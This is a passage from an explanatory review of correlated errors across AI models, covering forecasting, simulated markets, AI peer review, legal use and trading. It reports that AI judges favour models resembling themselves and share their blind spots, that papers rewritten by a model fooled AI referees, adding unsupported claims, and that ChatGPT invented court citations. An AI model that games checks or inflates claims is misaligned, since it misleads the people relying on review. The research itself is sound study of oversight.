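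Earlier evidence on that total is discouraging. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that classified text, images and speech, using 11 datasets. It counted the cases that every available system got wrong. Individual systems improved over time, but the improvements rarely reduced that count, because they mostly helped people whom another system had already classified correctly.

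For example, suppose two speech systems each fail on 20 of 100 speakers, and both fail on ten of the same speakers. If one developer fixes six failures, all on speakers the other system already understood, its error rate falls from 20% to 14%, but the ten speakers whom neither system understands are no better off. The systems behind this result were older and narrower than today's foundation models, so it may not carry over, but it is a good reason to measure joint failures directly.

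### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

Jo objects that no one can say whether models agree too much without first deciding how much independent models would agree. Jo's coauthors include Nikhil Garg, who worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Manish Raghavan, who helped create the model of two employers.

Suppose half of the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 10% of the easy questions wrong and 50% of the hard ones, and at each level of difficulty their errors are independent. Each model is wrong 30% of the time overall, so someone who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the questions. The true figure is

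½ × (0.1 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.5 × 0.5) = 13%.

The extra four points give the two models an error correlation of 0.19, even though they share no blind spot except that both err more often on hard questions. For ten such models, the formula for the effective number of judges would give only 3.7.

Jo allowed for difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model *j* an ability *θ*, and gives each item *i* an easiness *d* and a number *a* for how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The probability that the model is right is then

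Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ),

where Φ is a function that converts any number into a probability. Once the method has estimated these quantities, whatever agreement they can't account for is evidence of monoculture. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so the 14,042 questions on HELM became 56,168 items, and a tempting wrong option counts as a hard one. This deals with the exam writers' traps as well. On both leaderboards, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

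However, the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the method will treat the shared failures as normal rather than as a sign of monoculture. When Jo analysed only OpenAI's models, they seemed unrelated, though they probably share much of their design and training. Their similarity showed up only after Jo added other companies' models, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models missed.

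A more complicated baseline doesn't solve this, because Jo proves that one can always be found to fit any set of results. With ten models, for example, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of right and wrong answers to a question. An analyst could group the questions by pattern and assume that each group is naturally hard for the models that got it wrong. The baseline would then account for all the agreement between models.

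Jo therefore doesn't conclude that models are independent. On HELM, the models differ mainly in overall accuracy, so the data can't show whether they fail on the same questions because the questions are hard for all models or because the models are similar. On Hugging Face, the models fall into two groups that match who built them and what they built them from, rather than a division between subjects such as mathematics and reading. Jo takes this as evidence of some monoculture.

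The right baseline depends on the question. For a person whose unusual career makes her résumé hard to read, it hardly matters why two employers' models both misjudged it. A company deciding whether to pay for a second model should use the 13% in the example, because that is the real rate of joint failure. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. A human recruiter might help a great deal if the résumé is hard only for models that learned from the same text, but won't help much if it is hard for any reader. The most useful evidence would come from people answering the same questions as the models, and neither leaderboard comparison includes them.

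### Errors in forecasting real events

Forecasting questions avoid some of the problems of exam questions because nobody writes tempting wrong answers for them and events eventually show which answer was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast such things as elections and new technologies. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question. All three models are now several generations old.

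Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, which average 0.77. The events had happened between 2019 and 2025, so the models' training data might have covered some of them. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78. By the formula for the effective number of judges, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 1.3 that Spiro gives.

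Spiro compares this correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people, and concludes that the models are in effect a single oracle. But this way of measuring errors produces high correlations even among good forecasters. Suppose two people both give a 10% chance to each of ten unrelated events, and one event happens. Both have an error of 0.1 on nine questions and −0.9 on the other, so their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 must reflect events that nobody could have predicted. A fair comparison would calculate the correlation in the same way for individual Metaculus users on the same questions.

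Other results in the study are better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They were also much less accurate than the Metaculus community. The community's Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161, so nearly half of the best model's squared error was avoidable. The models were at a disadvantage, though, because they saw only each question's title and background, while people could follow the news.

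If people copy the models, these errors could spread to human forecasts. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, comparing the last community forecast before that month with the first after January 2023. Forecasts had moved towards the answers the models would give, with a correlation of 0.20. But they had also moved towards the truth, as forecasts do when news arrives, and after Spiro allowed for that, the models' separate effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

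The community moved an estimated 0.23 points towards the models for every ten points by which they disagreed with it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.27 points away from the models to 0.73 points towards them. Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the estimate, so it can't show that there was no effect. The interval does make a large effect unlikely, but only for the first few months after ChatGPT appeared. None of the three models whose forecasts Spiro used was available then, and people who took advice from a chatbot would have been using a weaker one. The result therefore provides very little evidence about how forecasters behave in 2026.

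Spiro also sorted questions by subject and found that the models' biases resembled the biases people had before ChatGPT's release. On technology questions, for example, both overestimated the chance of a yes by about 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that models learned these biases from human writing and might now reinforce them in people. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only five subjects, one of which has just 16 questions from before the release, so the resemblance could be chance. It disappeared after the release, which could also be chance.

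### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, write that ten forecasters in a prediction market, all trained on people's preferences, are worth about 1.4 independent ones. This figure has begun to circulate in research on AI trading, but it describes neither models from ten different companies nor predictions of real events.

The figure comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), in which ten copies of one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, traded in a simulated market. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Each copy started with $100, was shown the current price of each answer, and bet when its confidence in an answer was higher than the price. The copies' errors had a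 correlation of 0.70, which gives an effective number of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4.

The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, while a single copy did so 70.2% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so the other nine copies did not detectably improve accuracy. Accuracy also did not improve when Begin and colleagues raised the number of copies from five to 40. This is unsurprising, because identical forecasters can differ only by the randomness in their answers.

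Begin and colleagues also compared small models from four families, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM. Errors had a correlation of 0.40 between models from different families, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model. At a correlation of 0.40, four models would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and ten would be equivalent to about 2.2, which matches what Kohli found for nine models on another task. The test used by Begin and colleagues was built from popular misconceptions, which probably makes any group of models look more alike than they would on ordinary questions.

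The experiment's most useful result is that preference optimization can raise the correlation between copies of a model. In this step, which usually comes last in training, developers train the model on pairs of answers, one of which people or other models have marked as better. Begin and colleagues compared models from just before and just after it. In the Tulu 3 family, from the research institute AllenAI, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. The researchers suggest that the training pushes each copy towards the single kind of answer that scores best, so the copies vary less.

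After preference optimization, the larger model's copies made more correlated errors, but its error rate also fell from 32.1% to 21.9%. If those rates and correlations hold for a typical pair of copies, the share of questions that both got wrong fell from about 20.4% to 17.6%, so sharing the improved model is safer than sharing the old one. Still, individual errors fell by about a third and joint errors by only about a seventh, much as Toups and colleagues would have predicted. In the 8-billion-parameter model, where accuracy barely improved, joint errors rose from about 25% to 29%.

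### The range of things models say

Models can be alike in more than their mistakes. If a million people ask about their country's history and all get the same five facts, they may learn nothing false but still miss everything else that historians know. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

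*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), by researchers at the University of Copenhagen, Stanford and several other universities, measured how varied the factual claims in 27 models' answers were. The researchers asked the models questions on 155 topics covering 12 countries and collected 1.7 million responses, about 400 for each model and topic. They then broke the responses down into 70 million separate claims.

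The models' answers became substantially more varied over three years, which is good evidence that new generations of models need not be less varied than earlier ones. But larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Letting a model look up documents before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation) could increase variety. On country-specific topics, what the models had learned in training reflected English sources more than sources in the local language.

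These results don't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that better models agree more, because the two measure different things. A model that makes forty distinct claims about Danish housing has a wider range than one that makes ten, even if every rival model gets the same date wrong. Some of the variety could also consist of errors, since there are many more wrong dates than right ones. Answers can therefore be more varied without providing a more independent check. The preference for English sources is more worrying, because it could give models from different developers blind spots about the same countries.

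### Whether diversity can be restored

The simplest way to make copies of a model disagree is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.5, the correlation between copies fell from 0.85 to 0.21, but each copy's error rate rose from 29% to 38%. At those rates, two copies would both be wrong about 20% of the time instead of 26%. That would help an applicant who needs only one of two employers to judge her correctly. But employers choose the setting, and raising it would make their screening less accurate.

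Giving the copies different roles worked better. Begin and colleagues told ten copies of Llama to reason in roles such as skeptic or domain expert, and the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. That is nearly as low as the 0.40 they got by mixing two families of models, and it costs almost nothing. But somebody has to assign the roles, and ten rival firms that each want the best answer may all write much the same instructions.

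Firms might choose to differ if they benefited from it. Kim and colleagues cite Raghavan (2024), who models a game in which players gain from being both accurate and different from their rivals. A player there may do better with a noisier or less popular language model than with the most accurate one. This works only if the firms, or the models they use, can differ.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), by Ballestero and colleagues, tests this with a game. A model names any city in the world while another player, using an identical copy of the model, does the same. The instructions promise a reward only if the names match in one version of the game, and only if they differ in the other. Ballestero and colleagues found that models, like people, gave less similar answers when the reward was for differing, but were worse than people at keeping their answers different.

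The difficulty is partly that two copies that can't communicate can't agree that one will say Paris and the other Lagos, so each has to choose at random from a long list. If a model says Paris half of the time and ten other cities 5% of the time each, two copies will match in 27.5% of games. If it chose evenly among a thousand cities, they would match in 0.1%. People have the same problem, but they can draw on different home towns and holidays. An organization could make the copies differ, for instance by giving each one its own randomly drawn list of cities. But no city is a wrong answer in this game, whereas varied medical diagnoses are useful only if some of them are right.

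Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study that harder problem mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. (Jon Kleinberg also devised the two-employer model with Raghavan.) The paper examines whether developers can use one set of training data to produce several models that are each accurate and seldom all wrong about the same person.

Let *q* be the chance that a model trained once on a random sample of data misjudges a particular applicant. If *k* firms each trained a model on their own sample, the chance that all of them would misjudge her is *q*ᵏ. With three firms and *q* at 20%, that is 0.8%. If the firms have to share one sample, the chance depends on what causes the errors in training.

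Sometimes models fail together because of a gap in their shared data. Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand has an unusual kind of degree, and the shared sample contains 1,000 people. The chance that nobody in it has that degree is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Every model may then reject all such applicants, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified ones. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 people, and 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid the need for more data. In general, the amount of data has to grow in proportion to log(1/*γ*), where *γ* is the acceptable chance of joint failure.

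At other times the error comes from the random choices a computer makes during training. Retraining on the same data with a new random seed, the number that determines those choices, then gives the applicant a fresh chance. Cohen and colleagues show that this works when the training method is replicable, meaning that with a fixed seed it nearly always produces the same model from different samples. Because the choice of sample hardly affects the result, whether a model misjudges the applicant must depend mostly on the seed. Firms can therefore all use replicable training and still make nearly independent errors about her, as long as their seeds differ. The chance that all of them misjudge her then shrinks exponentially as the number of firms grows.

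Their guarantee helps only people whom a single model usually judges correctly. If most seeds lead to the wrong decision about someone, trying more of them won't help much. Cohen and colleagues show that an accurate model leaves few people in this position. If a training method has a 99% chance of producing a model that is wrong about no more than 2% of people, then *q* is below one half for at least 94% of them. The rest could easily include the applicants with the unusual degree. Cohen and colleagues also advise against adopting replicable training just for this purpose. They suggest that splitting the data and training each model on its own part may be better if the aim is a low average rate of joint failure.

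The theory covers yes-or-no decisions by models trained on correctly labeled examples. Foundation models, however, learn from text that contains the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and retraining with a new seed won't remove a mistake that most of the text repeats. Training a leading model from scratch several times would also be very expensive. The results of Begin and colleagues suggest that varying preference optimization would be a cheaper place to start, because it comes late in training and accounts for much of the similarity between copies. A developer could train several versions from one base model, each on the preferences of different people, and sell them to competing firms. The versions might not be equally accurate, though, and a firm told that its rival had the better one would probably ask to switch.

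## Peer review and other checking done by AI models

Organizations use AI models to check work as well as to do it. If a checking model tends to make the same mistakes as whoever did the work, it won't catch them. The claim that consolidation lets errors go unnoticed for longer depends largely on how often this happens. Scientific peer review is a good place to study this because some large AI conferences publish their reviews and several have run experiments with AI referees.

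In peer review, journal editors or conference organizers send a paper to several experts, called referees, who look for faults and advise whether to accept it. A referee has to be competent enough to notice that, say, a drug trial had too few patients. She has to be independent of the author, since a colleague who runs the same flawed test in her own laboratory will probably approve of it. She should also be independent of the other referees, or her report will add little to theirs. And she must be willing to object, which takes effort and brings her no reward.

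### How many reviews language models already write

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which are running out of referees. AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to review them. Many referees at such conferences now use language models, with or without permission.

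*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) estimates that language models wrote the entire text of 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). More than half of the reviews showed some use of AI. Emi's company, Pangram, sells the detector behind these figures. When he ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, written before ChatGPT's release, it labelled none fully AI-generated.

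That check can't show how the detector classifies reviews that a person wrote and a model then polished. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) estimates that the detector wrongly flags about 3% of such reviews. *Sem-Detect* (2026) introduces a rival detector that works at the level of meaning and compares the two on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers.

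| Label given to the review | Pangram's detector | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human, refined by AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

The 3% error rate is too small to explain the gap. Even if people wrote 61% of the reviews and had models polish them, that error rate would add less than two percentage points to Pangram's figure. The two detectors evidently distinguish polishing from writing differently, and nobody has the true labels. The distinction matters because a referee is still a separate judge if she forms her own view and has a model tidy the English, but not if she submits the model's opinion as hers.

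Emi found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. He concludes that referees were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews, since polishing a review's wording shouldn't change its score. That is plausible, though generous or hurried referees may also use AI most.

The evidence that AI use in peer review is growing is stronger than the evidence on how common it is. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) estimated from word frequencies that about 27% of ICLR 2025 reviews had substantial AI text, nearly double the share a year earlier. Up to 49% of metareviews, the summaries in which senior researchers called area chairs recommend a decision, also had substantial AI text. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) used another detector and also found that the share at ICLR rose every year from 2022 to 2025.

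Conferences have struggled to control referees' use of AI. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) sent referees PDFs with hidden watermarks that could reveal whether someone had given a paper to a language model. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1% of all reviews broke a no-AI rule that the referees had explicitly accepted, and that ICML rejected 497 papers in response. Detectors that don't rely on watermarks are a riskier basis for punishment. *Gen-Review* (2025) reports that one of them flagged six reviews as AI-generated even though they were written between 2019 and 2022, when the public had no such models.

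### What happened when a conference added an AI review

AAAI openly used AI in peer review in 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review gave no score and did not replace any human reviewer. The system examined each paper in five passes, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work, and it criticized and revised its own draft. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

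The organizers then asked authors and committee members to rate AI and human reviews on nine qualities, on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher on six, with their largest lead (0.67 points) in identifying technical errors. But respondents thought that AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and were more likely to exaggerate minor problems. The survey was voluntary, so its 5,834 responses may not be representative.

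Committee members' answers suggest that AI and human referees miss different things. About 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the review changed their evaluation of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors planted one at a time in published papers. It caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model with a single simple prompt. It did best on errors of correctness, catching 76%, and worst on errors about a paper's significance, catching 45%. Similarly, the most common complaint in written comments on the pilot was that AI reviews judged novelty and importance badly.

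The planted errors are better evidence than the survey because the right answers were known. But no human referees read the altered papers, so the test can't show whether people would have caught more. Language models also planted the errors and decided whether each review had found them. If models are better at noticing errors invented by models than errors made by scientists, 64% overstates how often they would catch scientists' errors.

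ICLR had earlier used AI to improve human reviews instead of adding AI-written ones. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system commented on over 20,000 reviews. The comments arrived about an hour after the referee submitted her review, and she could ignore them. About 27% of the referees who received comments revised their reviews. This order protects the referee's independence fairly well, because she has to form a view before she sees the AI's comments.

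### Whether AI referees agree too much

AAAI gave each paper only one AI review. A conference that replaced its referees with AI would need several reviews per paper, and Baumann and colleagues tested how much these would differ. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR papers, then converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording. They used these lists to calculate how similar any two reviews were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

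| Average similarity | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviews of the same paper | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.47 | 0.65 (GPT), 0.55 (Claude) |

The second row is more worrying because similar reviews of different papers suggest that the models repeat stock criticisms, whereas two reviews of the same paper ought to mention some of the same things. A question about how the method handles something, in those words, appeared in 21.7% of Claude's reviews. No phrase was nearly as common in the human referees' reviews.

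Some of this similarity arises because Baumann and colleagues gave every AI referee the same instructions. The difference was much smaller in the real ICLR 2026 reviews, whose referees presumably used a variety of models and prompts. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if Pangram had labelled them fully AI-generated, and 0.467 otherwise. A random pair of reviews labelled fully AI-generated would be more similar than a random pair of the others about 58% of the time. The measure can't distinguish reviews that raise the same objection from reviews that merely sound alike, although the difference grew when Baumann and colleagues looked only at the sections on weaknesses and questions.

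Scores are easier to interpret. In the experiment, two AI referees' scores had a correlation of 0.49, while AI and human scores had a correlation of only 0.15. The models seem to share standards that people don't. Their agreement would be harmless if they were just better at detecting a quality that people also detect, but then two sets of human scores would correlate at only about 0.05, which would make them almost pure noise. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because with so few papers the true correlation between AI and human scores could easily be twice as high.

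Human scores also predict the final decision better than AI scores do. Baumann and colleagues examined 8,015 papers that had received both kinds of review. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This comparison is unfair to the AI reviews, though Baumann and colleagues treat the gap as a practical drawback of monoculture. Most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging several scores removes some of the noise. Area chairs also base their decisions partly on the human scores.

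### Whether AI referees are willing to object

AI referees tend to give high scores. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, GPT gave papers an average of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude gave 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human referees, even though the instructions called for very high standards. Sharma and colleagues had an older model, GPT-4o, review papers from ICLR 2025, and it scored nearly all of them between 6 and 7, regardless of quality. A referee that scores this way may list many criticisms without helping to decide which papers to reject.

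People who use AI seem to correct some of its leniency. Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews gave the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points more than human reviews did, but treated good papers about the same. The models aren't always lenient, either. When GPT-4o read the referees' reports and recommended decisions, it accepted 44 of 230 papers, while the area chairs accepted 107. A conference could probably tune a model to reject the right number of papers, but it would be harder to make the model choose correctly which papers to reject.

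### AI judges and models like themselves

A referee from the author's own school of thought may miss an error because she believes it too. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges have the same problem. They first needed a measure of similarity that didn't depend on accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree often even if they have nothing else in common.

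Their measure, called CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each gives the right option an average probability of 80%. Independent models would agree on the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and on one of the three wrong ones with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.013, for a total of about 0.653. If the two models agree 75% of the time, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. The measure uses the probabilities that models give to every option instead of just their top choices, so it distinguishes a confident shared error from a near tie.

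Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge answers that 39 models had written to difficult exam questions. The judges marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the official one. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. One large model from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers right, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order.

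Part of the correlation arises because good models resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A judge can favour a similar model because the two share errors, even if it has no preference for a familiar style. For example, a judge that has wrongly learned that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy will accept the same wrong answer from another model. Choosing a judge from another company therefore helps only if the two models have learned different things.

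This becomes less likely as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Jo's objection to such comparisons applies here too, because the measure of chance agreement assumes that all questions are equally hard. But Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the trend. They acknowledge that their results are correlational. To show that similarity itself biases a judge, researchers would have to make one model less similar to the other without making it worse.

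Differences between models also seem to help when one is trained on another's answers. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes.

The closest evidence from real peer review, which appeared in 2026, is more reassuring. Sharma and colleagues found no clear evidence that AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers. When they compared reviews of the same paper, AI-assisted reviews scored AI-assisted papers 0.34 points higher than human reviews did and other papers 0.24 points higher, a difference that could be chance. Without that same-paper comparison, the gap was wider (0.63 points against 0.25) because AI-assisted papers were more often weak, and AI-assisted reviews gave weak papers higher scores whether or not AI had helped write them. However,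 this study measured whether papers contained AI text, while Goel and colleagues measured whether two models made the same mistakes. A referee's model could score AI-assisted papers without favouring them and still miss every error that it shares with the author's model.

Gradient Institute advises organizations that use AI checkers to combine them with human review and fixed rules, and to treat unanimous agreement on an ambiguous case as a possible warning sign. The advice is sensible, but following it requires investigating cases where nothing appears to be wrong, and that work is easy to cut from a budget.

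### Papers written for the referee

An author can test her paper on an AI model as often as she likes before submitting it, which she can't do with an anonymous human referee. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each of the 60 papers in their study, along with its AI review, and asked for a rewrite that would score higher. The rewrites included no new experiments, but AI referees scored them an average of 0.45 points higher on a 10-point scale (1 to 10). Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Some of the gain may reflect clearer writing, but the rewriting model also added interpretations that the results didn't support.

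The same trick worked on AI referees from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A method that works on a widely used model works wherever people use that model, while someone who learns how to flatter one human referee learns little about how to flatter the next.

AI feedback before submission can also be useful. ICML offered authors comments from a Google tool before its 2026 deadline, and the tool checked about 4,500 papers. The conference kept these comments separate from peer review and didn't show them to referees. If it had then used the same tool as a referee, the second check would have added very little, because authors would already have fixed the errors the tool could detect.

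Rewriting also made the papers more alike, raising the average similarity between the openings of two papers from 0.497 to 0.529. This is a change in how scientists write, and they might still study as many different things as before.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million natural science papers and found that research using AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other research. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't.

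Neither figure shows what AI caused. AI works best where data are plentiful, so researchers who already studied popular, well-documented subjects may have adopted it first, and productive scientists may be quicker to try new tools. The study also includes decades of older machine learning, so it does not measure the effects of language models. Still, a narrower range of topics would weaken peer review in a way referees could not repair, because they can judge only the papers that people write.

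### Courts where both sides ask the same model

Opposing lawyers have a stronger incentive to find errors than referees do, because each gains from the other's mistakes. But if they search for precedents with the same model, they may both miss the same case, and then neither can point it out to the judge, who might miss it too.

So far this risk has been argued for but not measured. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* warns that small errors could build up as courts follow one another's precedents, but it bases the warning on Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring. The measurements it reports are of people working on their own tasks, such as law students who drafted contracts better and faster with GPT-4. They don't show whether opposing lawyers who both use GPT-4 make the same mistakes.

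A 2024 American insurance case shows how people who consult the same AI model could all miss the same meaning of a word. The dispute depended on the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", so Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for it. He also asked about "toboggan", which means a knitted cap in some regions, but ChatGPT mentioned only the sled. If a contract from one of those regions came to court and everyone involved asked the same model, they might all overlook the cap.

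Invented precedents are less of a problem for an adversarial system than relevant ones that nobody cites. A New York court rejected a brief that cited more than half a dozen cases made up by ChatGPT, and anyone who looked them up could find that they didn't exist. When a real case is left out, the briefs contain no false citation to check. Newsom disclosed his questions and the model's answers, and recommends that other judges do the same, which at least lets the losing side see what the model left out. The EU's AI Act allows AI to support judges but requires people to make the final decision. That rule keeps a person responsible for the decision, but it doesn't make the judge's view independent if she and both lawyers consulted the same model.

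### Replacing referees or adding to them

AI reviewers would not need to be very reliable to improve on human referees. Baumann and colleagues, who oppose AI reviews, cite experiments at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, which found that about half of accepted papers would have received a different decision from other referees. Another study found no correlation between accepted papers' review scores and their later citations. Referees have also formed rings to approve one another's papers. And when referees disagree, the reason may be that one was tired rather than that they have different expertise. An AI checker reads the last appendix as carefully as the first page, and it can check calculations in many papers that nobody would otherwise check.

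Baumann and colleagues reply that people's errors are scattered enough to partly cancel out, but models' errors are not. This is a good argument against a panel made up entirely of models, but a weaker one against a single AI review alongside human ones. To see why, suppose every referee, human or AI, has an error variance of 1, and the correlation between the errors of any two referees is 0.2, unless both are models, when it is 0.6. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values.

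| Panel | Error variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Three people | 0.47 |
| Two people and one model | 0.47 |
| One person and two models | 0.56 |
| Three models | 0.73 |
| Three people and one model | 0.40 |
| Three people and three models | 0.40 |

One model can replace one person without making the panel worse, or improve the panel if it joins as an extra member. Adding a second and third model to a panel of three people brings no further improvement, because their judgments mostly repeat the first model's. Three models would do better than three people if the models' error variance were below about 64% of people's.

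The table also assumes that people keep working as before. Referees who can read an AI review first may defer to it, which would make their errors more correlated with the model's. Those who expect the model to check the mathematics may stop checking it themselves. AI reviews meant to add to human scrutiny could then replace it, even if no conference had decided that they should.

Two experiments in 2026 address parts of this question. NeurIPS is comparing referees who work alone with referees who use a language model, either freely or with structured guidance. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which are which. University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a study of how useful and accurate AI reviews are at a language-processing conference, where the AI reviews play no part in decisions. Both experiments should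 help show whether AI improves individual reviews, but neither tests what happens when a model replaces a referee.

A decisive test would compare three kinds of panel reviewing the same papers: the usual referees, the usual referees plus a model, and a panel in which models replaced some of the people. The papers would need to contain errors the organizers already knew about, preferably real ones that other scientists had later exposed. The organizers would compare the share of serious errors that every member of a panel missed, along with the number of false alarms. Agreement with past decisions would not be a suitable measure, because those decisions contain the referees' own mistakes. Conferences would also have to repeat the test every year or two, because authors would learn what raises the models' scores and referees would get used to having the models.

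## Financial markets in which AI models trade

Unlike a referee who finds a mistake in a paper, a trader who finds a mistake in a price can make money from it. If a share is worth £12 and sells for £10, anyone who knows this can buy it, and the purchases push its price towards £12. Pricing errors should therefore be short-lived. But the correction depends on some traders disagreeing with the rest, since nobody can buy unless somebody else is willing to sell.

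### How similar traders move a price away from value

Suppose a hundred investors each estimate what a share is worth, with errors that have a standard deviation of £2, and the price settles at the average estimate. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the price's error is only 20p, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it is £1.11. Someone with a better estimate could still profit by correcting the price, but would need enough money to outweigh the others.

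Similar investors can also move an asset's price without changing their minds about what it is worth. In August 2007, many American hedge funds that picked shares with computer models lost heavily within three days, although the overall stock market did not crash. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo inferred that at least one large fund had sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps because it needed cash. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that other funds also owned. Those funds then sold to limit their losses, which lowered the prices further. Much of the price movement reversed on the fourth day.

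Khandani and Lo didn't have the funds' trading records and reconstructed this by simulating a typical strategy, so the details are uncertain. If they are right, the funds got into trouble together without sharing a model or a supplier. They had separate owners and wrote their own software, but similar research and data had led them to buy similar shares.

### AI traders who know roughly what an asset is worth

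Lo later helped to test whether AI traders' similarity is dangerous. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market for one asset with three kinds of participant:

- AI traders, who receive recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and an imprecise signal of the asset's true value.
- Noise traders, who buy and sell at random.
- A market maker, who trades with anyone at prices 0.5% apart.

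In each of 100 rounds, the price rose if traders asked to buy more than they asked to sell, and fell if they asked to sell more. The asset was worth $100 at first, $120 after a third of the rounds, and $90 after another third. The AI traders in each market were all copies of a single model, and Ross and colleagues varied the share of traders that were AI.

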